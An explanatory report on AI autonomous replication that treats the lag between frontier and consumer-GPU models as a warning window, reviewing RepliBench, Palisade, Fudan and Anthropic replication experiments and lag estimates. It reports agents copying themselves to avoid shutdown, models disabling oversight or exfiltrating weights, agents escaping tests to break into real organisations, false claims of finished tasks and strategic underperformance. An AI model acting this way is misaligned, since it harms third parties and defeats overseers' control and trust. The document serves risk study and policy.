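# The lag between frontier AI and consumer-GPU models as a warning window for autonomous replication

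## What the warning window is and where the idea comes from

The warning window is the time between when a frontier model can copy itself onto other computers and keep running there without human help, and when a model small enough for a home computer can do the same. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. The idea is based on recent years, in which small models that anyone can download have matched frontier models on several benchmarks some months later. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, estimates the delay at 6 to 12 months. If the ability to replicate spreads in the same way, the date a frontier model gains it can be used to estimate roughly when a small model will.

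The models in this report are language models, which can write code and operate other software by producing text. A model's weights are a file of billions of numbers that stores what it learned in training. Frontier models usually run in data centres, and most of their developers keep the weights private and answer customers' requests over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, though the larger ones still need a server with several expensive chips. A consumer-sized model is an open-weight model that fits on one consumer GPU, a graphics card sold for home computers. The usual example is Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory and, according to Epoch AI, can hold a model of up to about 40 billion weights. Fitting that many weights on the card requires quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits per weight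 to 4 shrinks a model of that size from 80 GB to 20 GB, with some loss of quality. The lag is the number of months between a frontier model reaching some level of performance and a consumer-sized model reaching it.

### Autonomous replication

The concept comes from the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a team that has since become METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2023 Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined what they called autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

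- make money
- use money or other resources to get more computing power
- install its own weights and supporting software on new systems, and improve itself
- recognise when a strategy is failing and try another

Plain autonomous replication requires less. An AI agent only has to obtain computing power, install a working copy of itself there and keep the copy running without human help. (An agent is a model plus a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act.) An agent that did this on an idle machine would have replicated, even if it could not earn money. The replication threshold is a chosen, stated level of this ability, and the warning window opens when a frontier model crosses it. Where to set the threshold was an open question from the start. *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, by a colleague on the same evaluation work, offered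 ARA as a tentative, qualitative threshold and asked readers whether the proposed tasks set it too early or too late.

The 2023 definition by Kinniment and colleagues does not require that a system be able to steal its own weights or otherwise escape its developer. They wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk if the weights had already leaked, in which case the system would have access to its weights and a malicious person could train it further. Both conditions normally hold for open-weight models, which makes this feature of the definition important for home computers.

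The team also tested the idea by building four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and giving each 12 tasks, ranging from looking up a figure on Wikipedia to retraining an open-weight model on a rented server. The tasks were meant to be easier than ARA, so an agent that failed most of them was probably far from it. The agents completed only the easiest. The team concluded that these agents were far from the threshold, but declined to say the same of the next generation of models, or even of the same models after more training. Their own results gave some support to this caution. The released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than a pre-release version, although the fine-tuning in between was meant to make the model helpful and harmless, not better at replication. The results therefore depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out what a model can do. That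 remains a difficulty, although the 2023 models are long out of date.

### What a provider controls

While a model runs on its provider's servers, the provider can train it to refuse some requests, monitor its use, close accounts and, as a last resort, switch it off for everybody. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) contrasts this with publishing the weights, which gives up that control irreversibly because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

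When a model runs on a home computer, the monitoring, the account and the central off switch are all gone. Refusals remain because training puts them into the weights, but whoever holds the file can train them out again. They were never a very strong barrier anyway. When agents refused a task in the 2023 tests, the human overseers tried to override the refusal and usually succeeded, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted to learn what the agents could do rather than what they were inclined to do.

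Someone who runs a large open-weight model on rented servers is in an intermediate position, because the model's developer can no longer control how it is used but the cloud company can. Pilz and colleagues point out that cloud companies have cut off customers before (Amazon's cloud business dropped the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021), and they suggest that such companies could check who their customers are and shut down harmful models quickly. No cloud company can shut down a model running on a privately owned graphics card. The owner can still turn it off, but this helps only if the owner wants to and no copy has reached another machine.

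### Four dates

It helps to put the spread of the capability on a single line with four dates:

1. A frontier model crosses the replication threshold in its developer's private testing.
2. The developer releases that model, typically as a service on its own servers.
3. An open-weight model of any size matches it.
4. A consumer-sized model matches it.

The warning window runs from the first date to the fourth. The usable window is shorter, because people have to notice the crossing and then put a response in place:

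usable window = (date 4 − date 1) − time to notice − time to respond

In a hypothetical example, a model crosses the threshold in January, its developer releases it and publishes the test results in April, a large open-weight model matches it in October, and a consumer-sized model matches it the following January. The warning window is twelve months. The public learns of the crossing in April, which leaves nine months, so if a response takes six months to build, the usable window is three months. If the developer had published in January, the usable window would have been six months. The crossing date should be treated separately from the release date because people outside the company can usually start counting only at release, so a lag they measure between public releases leaves out the time the developer held the model back.

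The dates may be unevenly spaced, and some may never occur. If a developer decides never to release the model, there is no second date, but the third and fourth may still arrive. If a frontier developer publishes its weights, the second and third dates coincide. A thief who steals the weights gets privately what everyone would get at the third date, but theft alone does not bring the fourth date closer, because a frontier model is far too big for a graphics card.

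The word "matches" is also imprecise. One could compare models by their benchmark scores, by their time horizons (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate) or by a test of replication itself, which researchers have begun to try on small models. These measures could easily give different lags. Elicitation also continues after release. People can keep improving the harness and training of a model they downloaded a year ago, so the fourth date could in principle arrive without anyone releasing anything new.

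### Two different risks

A person might release a replicating agent on purpose, or an agent might begin to copy itself on its own initiative while doing something else. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks partly by who bears the main responsibility. In its terms, the first case is misuse and the second is misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* makes much the same distinction. If a recipe for a rogue AI is generally accessible, one ill-intentioned person is enough to create one, but people might also do so unwittingly.

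The warning window fits the first risk, a deliberate launch, fairly well. The model needs only the capability, because the person launching it supplies the intention. Until the third date, that person must either steal the weights or work through a provider that can refuse, monitor and disconnect them. After the third date they need rented or expensive hardware, and after the fourth they need only a gaming computer. So most people who might want to do this cannot do it between the first date and the fourth.

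The warning window is less useful for an agent that replicates on its own initiative. Such an agent needs a tendency to replicate as well as the ability, and it could first have both in the developer's own data centre, on or about the first date. The window would only just have opened, so it gives no warning of that case. It does give some warning of a later form of the same risk, in which large numbers of people run capable agents at home for ordinary purposes and no provider monitors them. Withholding a dangerous model does not remove this later risk. Pilz and colleagues argue that even if a leading developer correctly judges a model to be uncontrollable and never deploys it, the means of building a similar one keep spreading, which increases the chance that someone eventually deploys one.

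A test that overrides refusals, as the 2023 one did, therefore answers most of the question about deliberate launches and perhaps half of the question about agents that start on their own.

### Leaders first, others later

Pilz and colleagues argue that leading developers encounter a dangerous capability before it spreads, and they set out the assumptions this depends on. They adapted the argument from a 2020 paper by Aaron Tucker and colleagues, applying it to computing power instead of training data.

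Suppose a developer spends an amount of money *i* on computing power for training. The state of hardware, *f_h*, determines how many operations the money buys, and the state of algorithms, *f_a*, determines how good a model those operations produce. Performance *p* is then

*p* = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*)) = *f_c*(*i*)

where *f_c* stands for what they call compute efficiency. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so *f_c*(*i*) rises over time for every *i*. This has two consequences. Holding performance fixed, the money needed to reach it falls (the access effect). Holding the money fixed, the performance it buys goes up (the performance effect). The fall in cost can be steep. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

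Suppose a capability appears once performance passes a certain level. At any moment, more money buys more performance, so the biggest spender reaches that level first, a company with a moderate budget later, and an individual last. By then the biggest spender has reached a higher level. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to spread in the same order as harmless ones. They call the interval before malicious actors get hold of a dangerous capability a critical period, in which governments and companies can build defences or restrict its spread.

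This is recognisably the warning window, although its starting point varies. The authors count from when a leading developer discovers the capability in one place, and from when the developer discloses it in another. The difference is the time it takes to notice the capability. That could be long, because they also warn that developers who test carelessly may not discover what their models can do until the models are widely available.

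The model gives the order of events but not the time between them. Its curves are conceptual, and Pilz and colleagues make no claim about how steep they are. It also describes people training their own models, but a capable model is more likely to reach a home computer because a company with a large budget trains a small model and publishes the weights. Only one company has to do this, and Pilz and colleagues acknowledge the possibility when they relax their assumptions. The fourth date therefore depends on how much ability developers can fit into 40 billion weights and whether they choose to publish them, and it could come much sooner than falling training costs alone would suggest.

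They also discuss exceptions to the ordering. Some specialised models, such as those used in biology, may become dangerous with very little computing power. Replication seems unlikely to be such a case because it requires a broad mix of ordinary technical skills. A performance ceiling is the more relevant exception. Once extra performance stops being useful, the leaders can't extend their advantage and the others catch up.

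### Is replication the right thing to worry about?

On 31 May 2024, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety published *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* on the AI Alignment Forum, where it was debated at length in the comments. Segerie (2024) argued that the field was neglecting replication in the wild, and that open-weight models were the most worrying route to it. Once such a model can earn enough to pay for its own computing power and adapt to avoid detection, he argued, people cannot get rid of it, because it is on too many machines and a single surviving copy can start the spread again. He did not expect the first such systems to wipe out humanity, though he wrote in the comments that people would die. He was more afraid that selection would favour the copies that were best at surviving, and he put the probability of a gradual,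 irreversible loss of control at 60 per cent, given agents able to hide and to resist shutdown. He wanted a nonproliferation treaty. His estimate of the timing was "six months or five years", which suggests how little evidence there was to base one on.

The main reply came from Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, and his side of the thread appears in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*. He thought the threat was overrated for anything short of superintelligence. He argued that replicating agents would live at the fringes of society while people hunted them. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories with a fraction of the computing power, and they would become easier to find as they grew. He worried more that companies would meanwhile be handing sensitive work to millions of other AI systems, possibly misaligned ones. He added that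 ARA had begun as a benchmark that roughly tracks other dangers and is easier to measure, and that people had since mistaken it for a threat in its own right.

The historical point is about half right. Kinniment and colleagues did want a threshold that would help bound risk. But they also described what thousands or millions of copies might do with years of running time, from extortion to work on bioweapons, which would ordinarily count as a threat model.

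Hjalmar Wijk, one of their co-authors, conceded in a reply to Ngo that rogue agents would probably never control a serious share of the world's computing power, and said he was not arguing that fairly dumb replicating agents were the disaster to focus on. He defended a narrower claim, that agents of roughly human ability would be hard to shut down completely even if the world made a concerted effort, partly because untracked GPUs, including gaming cards, are spread all over the world. Other commenters doubted that there would be a concerted effort. One of them gave about a 60 per cent chance that humanity would respond cautiously enough to hunt down all autonomous AIs, noting that he knew of no law that forbids them to exist.

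Both sides of the argument are stronger when the models run on home computers. A consumer-sized model is necessarily behind the frontier, so Ngo's doubts about agents keeping pace with the laboratories apply even more strongly. But the thread was partly about much bigger models. Ryan Greenblatt, also replying to Ngo, guessed that the weights of the model in question might take up 5 terabytes even after quantization, which would require something like eight to twelve servers with eight data-centre chips each. Tracking machines of that kind is at least conceivable, but an agent that fits in 32 GB doesn't need them, which makes Wijk's worry about complete shutdown harder to answer.

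The remaining disagreement is mostly about what happens afterwards. Épiphanie Gedeon, who was planning further writing on the subject with Segerie, named two cruxes and was unsure about both: whether a replicating agent levels off or keeps growing in ability, and how long a growing one would take to become a real danger. When Ngo objected that an endemic nuisance does not justify talk of a point of no return, Segerie conceded that some of his language was too strong, but he still thought such agents might be very hard to stop. The fourth date marks the start of a lasting policing problem on Ngo's view, whereas Segerie's view is that it may be the last point at which prevention is possible.

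## Deciding which capability marks the start of the window

The warning window can't be measured until someone defines the replication threshold. It opens when a frontier model first meets that threshold and closes when a consumer-GPU model does. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, told agents to break into vulnerable servers and copy themselves across. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B, a consumer-sized model, did this along a chain of four machines without human help. If doing this once meets the threshold, the window has already closed. Nobody has shown that it has opened under a stricter threshold that also requires the copies to survive for weeks while people try to remove them.

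The window could start at roughly three points: when a frontier model passes tests of the component skills, when it completes the whole replication process in a laboratory, or when it survives against opposition. Testers can measure the component skills fairly easily but can hardly measure survival, even though survival is people's main worry.

### Testing the component skills

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built the most detailed test of the components. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, worked backwards from a successful replication to the abilities it would require. They adapted fault tree analysis, a method that engineers use to trace a failure to its possible causes, and arrived at four domains:

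- getting the model's weights out of the controlled environment that holds them
- obtaining resources, meaning the money or computing power to run new copies
- installing itself on new computers
- persisting there, which means keeping access and staying out of human control for long periods

AISI's *RepliBench* splits each domain into testable tasks, 86 in total, grouped into 20 families. (The blog post announcing it mentions 65 tasks and seven models, but a caption in the same post and the paper's abstract both give 86 tasks, and the abstract counts five models.) In one family, the agent has to open a cloud computing account, including simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it has to get past a simple Know Your Customer check, the identity check that financial companies run on new clients. In the family closest to actual replication, the agent has to install a copy of itself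 on another machine in a network, and the testers then check whether the copy can do the same.

The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 score above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest variants. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

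pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10

which reaches 50 per cent when *p* is only about 6.7 per cent. A model could therefore get this score on a task while failing fourteen attempts out of fifteen. Whether that is too lenient depends on what a failure costs. An agent looking for somewhere to run could try ten computers and would need only one of them, but each failed attempt also gives somebody a chance to notice.

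The models did best on tasks with a well-defined interface. Black and colleagues found that the models could rent machines from cloud companies, write programs that spread themselves, and copy weights out past simple security. The models had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check completely, and they struggled to get past more realistic defences around the weights and to set up a copy that would keep running reliably. AISI expected the identity check to get easier soon, because better image generators came out after the tests.

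Some of these failures matter less for models that run on home computers. Nobody has to extract the weights of an open-weight model, and a person who launches an agent deliberately can pass the identity check for it and pay its first bills. With that help, a model that failed two of the four domains outright might still be able to replicate.

AISI cautions that, given how it breaks replication into component tasks, a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate, but a model that can do them all might still fail to replicate. The test is therefore better for ruling out replication than for dating when it becomes possible. Even ruling it out depends on the breakdown being right. For example, an agent that fails an identity check can't use banks and some cloud companies, but it doesn't need to pass one to run on computers it has broken into.

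At the end of 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the success rate on its replication evaluations at 60 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. But AISI cautions in the same report that the models are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions" (quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*), partly because they have trouble getting into new computing resources and keeping access to them. AISI adds that the improvement has come only in controlled and simplified environments.

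Dating the start of the window from this trend, for instance from the month in which the average passed 50 per cent, can be misleading because an average over components doesn't show whether an agent can complete all of them. An agent that always succeeded at 12 of 20 necessary steps and always failed at the other 8 would score 60 per cent and never replicate, while one that succeeded at each step 60 per cent of the time would have the same score and occasionally complete all 20. AISI singles out access and persistence as weak steps, and an agent can't easily skip either.

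The figures are also getting old. They stop at the third quarter of 2025, and the success rate in Palisade's end-to-end test rose from 6 per cent with Claude Opus 4 to 81 per cent with Opus 4.6 within about a year.

### Completing the whole process

A test of the whole process avoids the problem with averages, because an agent that fails at any stage fails the test. It is also much harder to pass than a test of a single stage. An agent that passes each of four independent stages 80 per cent of the time completes all four only 41 per cent of the time. Import AI (2026) describes a study of an AI worm in which stage success rates of about 80, 53 and 88 per cent gave an overall rate of about 37 per cent, even though the researchers had supplied helper tools for the copying stage.

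Such results are hard to interpret mainly because the models are given tools, as an early example shows. In 2024 Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI systems had already crossed the "red line" of self-replication. They tested two open-weight models, one from Meta with 70 billion weights and one from Alibaba with 72 billion, in ten trials each. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, the Meta model produced a separate, working copy in 50 per cent of its trials and the Alibaba model in 90 per cent. In one scenario the agent had to copy itself when it detected that it was about to be shut down. In the other it had to make a copy that would go on to make further copies.

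The agents showed some resourcefulness in dealing with missing files and software conflicts, and they restarted the system when they had to. But the researchers had told them to replicate and had given them a harness with instructions, a planning component and tools for operating the computer. The trials did not require an agent to earn money, get past a login or withstand attempts to stop it. The experiment therefore tested installation, one of the four domains in *RepliBench*, under fairly easy conditions. The sample was also small, and five successes in ten trials gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 19 to 81 per cent for the true success rate.

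The same group published a follow-up in 2025. *SOCK* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for self-replication, cites the follow-up as documenting shutdown avoidance and chains of replication, and as finding that more capable models generally got further through the process. That correlation is probably more useful here than the headline claim. If replication depends largely on general ability, there is some reason to expect small models to acquire it as they have acquired other abilities, though not necessarily after the same delay.

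Models can do well on tests of the separate steps of replication but poorly on a test of the whole process, as an experiment that Anthropic published on 12 October 2026 shows. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion weights could carry out many of the steps but struggled to complete the sequence. For the full test, Anthropic's researchers set up eight simulated Android devices and released an agent on one of them. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion weights, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

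On a strict definition, even GLM-5.2 did not replicate, because it did not install a copy of itself. It was far too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a different, much smaller model on each of them. This matters because if the installed models can't carry on the process alone, switching off that one server stops the spread. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, also says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that the term "self-replicating" is "somewhat of a misnomer", partly because the research involves splitting a model across several devices, which is not how a worm or virus behaves.

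The researchers also left the devices without password protection, as Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* notes. By Anthropic's estimate, small models may catch up with GLM-5.2 before 2027, but catching up would only mean succeeding at a task from which the researchers had removed most of the need to break into devices.

In one test from the same research, copies inherited notes from earlier attempts, and success rates rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as high as 84 per cent in later ones, according to Scripps News. The weights presumably stayed the same, so a single model could fall below a threshold or well above it depending on whether its copies can leave each other notes. A real agent could do this, so a test that forbids it will underestimate what the agent can do.

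### Surviving against opposition

Security specialists have mostly objected that the targets in these experiments were poorly defended. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly" and expected the results to look far less scary in a company network with even moderate monitoring. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he singles out the models' size, because sending 100 GB through a company's network at every new break-in would be conspicuous. Live in the Future, a website that covered the same test, adds that organisations protect machines with expensive GPUs more carefully than almost anything else they own.

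Both points are reasonable for large models and company networks, but they apply less well to consumer-sized models. Such a model is about 20 GB, the size of a smallish video game, and hardly anyone monitors a home network for transfers of that kind. The amount of opposition an agent meets therefore depends on where it goes, and a threshold has to specify that amount.

Some simple arithmetic shows why a laboratory success rate can't settle the question of survival. Suppose that each copy makes *a* attempts on new computers before somebody removes it, and that each attempt succeeds with probability *s*. The average number of new copies per copy is then

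*R* = *a* × *s*

and the population tends to grow if *R* is above 1 and to die out if it is below. The laboratory tests estimate *s*. Take the 37 per cent from the worm study. If defenders remove each copy after two attempts, *R* is 0.74 and the outbreak fades. If they take long enough for four attempts, *R* is 1.48 and it spreads. The same test result fits both outcomes, and the difference between them lies entirely in how quickly people respond. (In reality *s* would also fall as the easy targets ran out or their owners fixed them.)

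Survival therefore looks like the most meaningful threshold, but it is a bad one to wait for. The direct way to find out whether an agent can survive on the open internet is to release it there, and by then a warning comes too late. Simulation is an alternative, but AISI left end-to-end tests in realistic security environments to future work and described them as a significant challenge because real systems are so complex. *SOCK* more modestly defines levels of replication and persistence and scores models against them. This at least treats persistence as a matter of degree, so testers can extend their tests from hours to days to weeks.

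### Ability and inclination

A model may be able to replicate without being inclined to. AISI reported at the end of 2025 that there was not yet evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The Fudan models and Palisade's agents replicated because researchers told them to.

When AISI introduced *RepliBench*, it suggested that lack of ability might be a bigger barrier to autonomous replication than lack of motive. It based this partly on earlier research in which models, under the right conditions, tried to disable oversight or copy their own weights out of human control. The test situations were artificial, and often built to make escape useful for a goal the model already had. The results show that a motive can appear when someone sets up the circumstances for it, but they provide little evidence of how often ordinary use would do so.

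In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to complete a cybersecurity challenge (CBS News, *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*). Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. It had told the models they had no internet access, but they did (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a single challenge. These incidents show that agents can, and sometimes will, break into real systems to finish a task. Breaking in is a large part of what replication requires, but the incidents do not show agents copying themselves to keep running.

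The break-ins weaken the objection about soft targets, because Anthropic's models reached the production systems of real organisations. They don't remove it, because getting into a system once is easier than installing a large model there and keeping it running undetected.

Reluctance can also make a model look less capable than it is. In the *RepliBench* tests, AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks when they had taken no action, notice that they were in a simulation and refuse to continue, or skip parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious. Counting all of these as failures would understate what the models can do. AISI also found that models can sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to. Mistaking reluctance for inability is a serious error when dating the start of the warning window, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train the reluctance out of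 it. Testers should therefore measure what a model can do once its reluctance has been removed, and report separately what it does unprompted.

### How developers' rules treat replication

The leading developers once had their own replication thresholds. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety measures to its models' abilities, used one based on component tasks. A model counted as showing early signs of autonomous self-replication if it succeeded on 50 per cent of a listed set of tasks in aggregate. This was one way to reach AI Safety Level 3, which calls for stricter protections.

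A commenter on the policy soon pointed out a flaw in its wording. It defined the ability by the test result, so if Anthropic's testers failed to bring out the behaviour, the model lacked the ability by definition. The commenter wanted the policy to define the ability first and treat the tests as evidence of it. Any threshold that rests on a test score has this problem. The score is also hard to interpret without knowing the tasks. AISI's 60 per cent in 2025 would clear a bar of 50 per cent, but AISI used different tasks, and the two figures are comparable only if the two sets of tasks are about equally hard.

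Anthropic later turned this trigger, which required stronger protections, into a checkpoint, which requires only a closer look at the model. It then dropped replication from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI once regarded self-replication with minimal human instruction as a critical risk, but it has since moved replication to a research category, for subjects it studies without requiring safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability.

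If Ngo is right that replication was always a convenient stand-in for more serious dangers, a company might do better to measure those dangers directly, for example by testing how much AI research a model can do. Replication in the narrow sense is also a poor guide to how much a frontier developer should protect its servers, because an agent that can copy itself but can't break out of a well-guarded data centre poses little threat there.

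None of that helps with home computers, where there is no guarded data centre to break out of. The retreat also makes the warning window harder to use, because neither company's framework now contains a replication threshold that would trigger required protections if crossed. Outsiders can't count on either company to tell them when the window opens. They will probably have to get the date from AISI, groups such as Palisade, or whatever results the companies choose to publish.

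### A usable threshold

A threshold suitable for the warning window should come after success at separate components, which small models already manage, and before proven survival in the wild, which would be too late. It has to fix the task, the success rate, the help allowed and the opposition. One version would be:

- Task: starting on one computer with access to its own weights, the agent gains the use of another computer that nobody has prepared for it, and installs a working copy of the same model there. The copy then does the same on a third computer. Both copies are still running after seven days.
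- Success rate: at least half of all attempts, over at least 50 attempts.
- Help allowed: an opening instruction, a general-purpose harness, a small budget for renting computers, and notes passed from one copy to the next. The agent gets no ready-made copying tools and no human help once it has started. Testers first train or prompt away any refusals.
- Opposition: the computers have current security updates and ordinary monitoring for their type, and a defender who doesn't know about the test removes anything suspicious. Nobody organises a wider hunt.

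The numbers are matters of judgment. Seven days is long enough for routine maintenance to catch a careless agent and short enough for the test to be repeated. A success rate of one half is conventional, and fifty attempts would measure it to within about 14 percentage points either way, compared with about 30 for ten attempts. Someone who thinks, as Segerie does, that a single surviving copy is enough to do lasting harm would want a much lower rate and would get an earlier date. The frontier model and the consumer-sized one should be tested against the same statement, because an easier test for the frontier model would make the window look longer than it is.

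The published experiments by Palisade and Anthropic fall short of this threshold, mainly because they involved too little opposition, so they can't show whether any model has crossed it. Given the July break-ins, a frontier model might well pass if someone ran the test.

Because the threshold requires a working copy, a small model could cross it sooner after the frontier model than its general ability would suggest. A frontier model needs servers, which companies guard, whereas a small model can run on a gaming computer, which its owner may barely look after. If each type of machine has its ordinary level of protection, copying is easier for the small model.

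## Choosing a figure for the lag

Nobody has measured the lag using the threshold proposed above, so any estimate of the warning window must rely on lags measured with other tests. Most published figures fall between three months and a year, and they differ mainly because the studies compared models of different sizes on different tasks. The best-known figure for home computers, Epoch AI's 6 to 12 months, is one of the older ones and is based on tasks that have little in common with replication.

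### Epoch AI's estimate for one graphics card

Epoch AI published this estimate in August 2025. To decide which models counted, it worked out how large a model an RTX 5090 could hold:

memory needed = weights + working memory for text + other software

The card's 32 GB equals 29.8 gibibytes (GiB), a slightly larger unit that software uses to measure memory. Epoch AI allowed 6.6 GiB for the text the model is working on and 2 GiB for other software, which leaves 21.2 GiB. A 4-bit model takes about 0.54 bytes per weight, so roughly 40 billion weights fit. The allowance for text covers only about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would take 15 GiB and lower the limit to about 25 billion weights. An agent that works for hours may need to hold even more text in memory, so 40 billion is probably a generous limit for replication.

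Epoch AI then fitted one trend line to the scores of the best small models and another to the scores of the best frontier models, and took the average distance between the lines in months. It did this for four measures:

- GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions: 7.4 months
- MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects: 7.3 months
- the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests: 6.3 months
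- LM Arena, a rating based on which of two models' answers users prefer: 12.4 months

The Artificial Analysis index included both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro at the time, so these are fewer than four independent results.

In one match from the table behind the estimate, Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, a model with 31 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 52 for OpenAI's o1. o1 was released on 5 December 2024 and the Qwen3 model on 29 July 2025, so the small model caught up on that index after 236 days, a little under eight months. It had not yet caught up on the other three measures, with 71 per cent against o1's 75 on GPQA Diamond, 81 against 84 on MMLU-Pro, and a rating of 1,382 against 1,398 on LM Arena.

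The data stop in August 2025, and the newest frontier model they include is GPT-5. They mostly measure question answering and user preference, whereas replication is long autonomous work in which errors accumulate. If steps are independent, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes a 20-step task 36 per cent of the time, and a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes it 12 per cent of the time. A small model can therefore be close to a frontier model on single questions and still be far behind it on long tasks.

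Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than its estimate. A few of its other choices lengthen the estimate. For example, it left out models that spill over into the computer's ordinary memory, and it thinks including them would modestly reduce the lag.

### Newer figures for open-weight models of any size

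Most research since then has compared frontier models with the best open-weight models of any size. In May 2026 Epoch AI put this lag at four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI re-estimated them many times from resampled data. The test was lenient, because an open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the re-estimates. Requiring it to have the higher score outright raises the average lag to six months. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months.

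Epoch AI gives two reasons why four months may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and the leading companies don't always release their best models. An estimate of the warning window has to include both the lag and any period when a company holds a model back.

The tasks most relevant to replication are in cybersecurity, because an agent often has to break into a computer before it can copy itself there. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model released in June, did about as well as the best models of February. The 7-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one of these, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude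 Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another large open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks five months after Opus 4.5's release. On the 32-step attack, however, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before V4-Pro and was never at the frontier for cyber.

This is some evidence that the lag grows with the length of the task. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. A replicating agent would need both abilities. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.

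Other measurements on cyber tasks give similar results. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GLM-5, an earlier model in the same series, was 5.7 months behind the frontier. The frontier time horizon had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so GLM-5 could manage tasks about half as long as frontier models could. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch's index of cyber abilities.

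Time horizons are very sensitive to how much text a model may produce. When the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex use 10 million tokens on the tasks it had failed, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That increase equals about ten months of progress at the current rate, which is longer than the lag itself. A comparison that gives one model a larger token budget than the other is therefore useless for measuring the lag.

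Frontier models have improved so quickly that a few months can make a large difference in ability, so a lag of several months is compatible with the large gaps that government testers have found. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models, whose developers keep the weights private. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2, still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin in tests by CAISI and AISI.

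### When these figures give a lower bound

GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 are far too large for a graphics card. Their lags are still informative about home computers, because every consumer-sized model is also an open-weight model. The first open-weight model of any size to reach a given score can't arrive later than the first consumer-sized one. On the same test and over the same period, then,

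lag for consumer-sized models ≥ lag for open-weight models of any size

This is only true for lags measured on the same test. A four-month lag on a broad index doesn't establish a minimum for cyber tasks, and a seven-month lag on cyber tasks doesn't establish one for anything else.

The lag may also be different for replication, where small models have an advantage because they are easier to copy. If a small model passed a replication test that every larger open-weight model had failed, the third and fourth dates would be the same day. Someone could train a small model specifically to replicate, or train it on a frontier model's outputs, and past averages for general-purpose models don't limit how soon that could work. A frontier developer can also publish a small model itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-20B in August 2025.

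### Consumer-sized models in 2026

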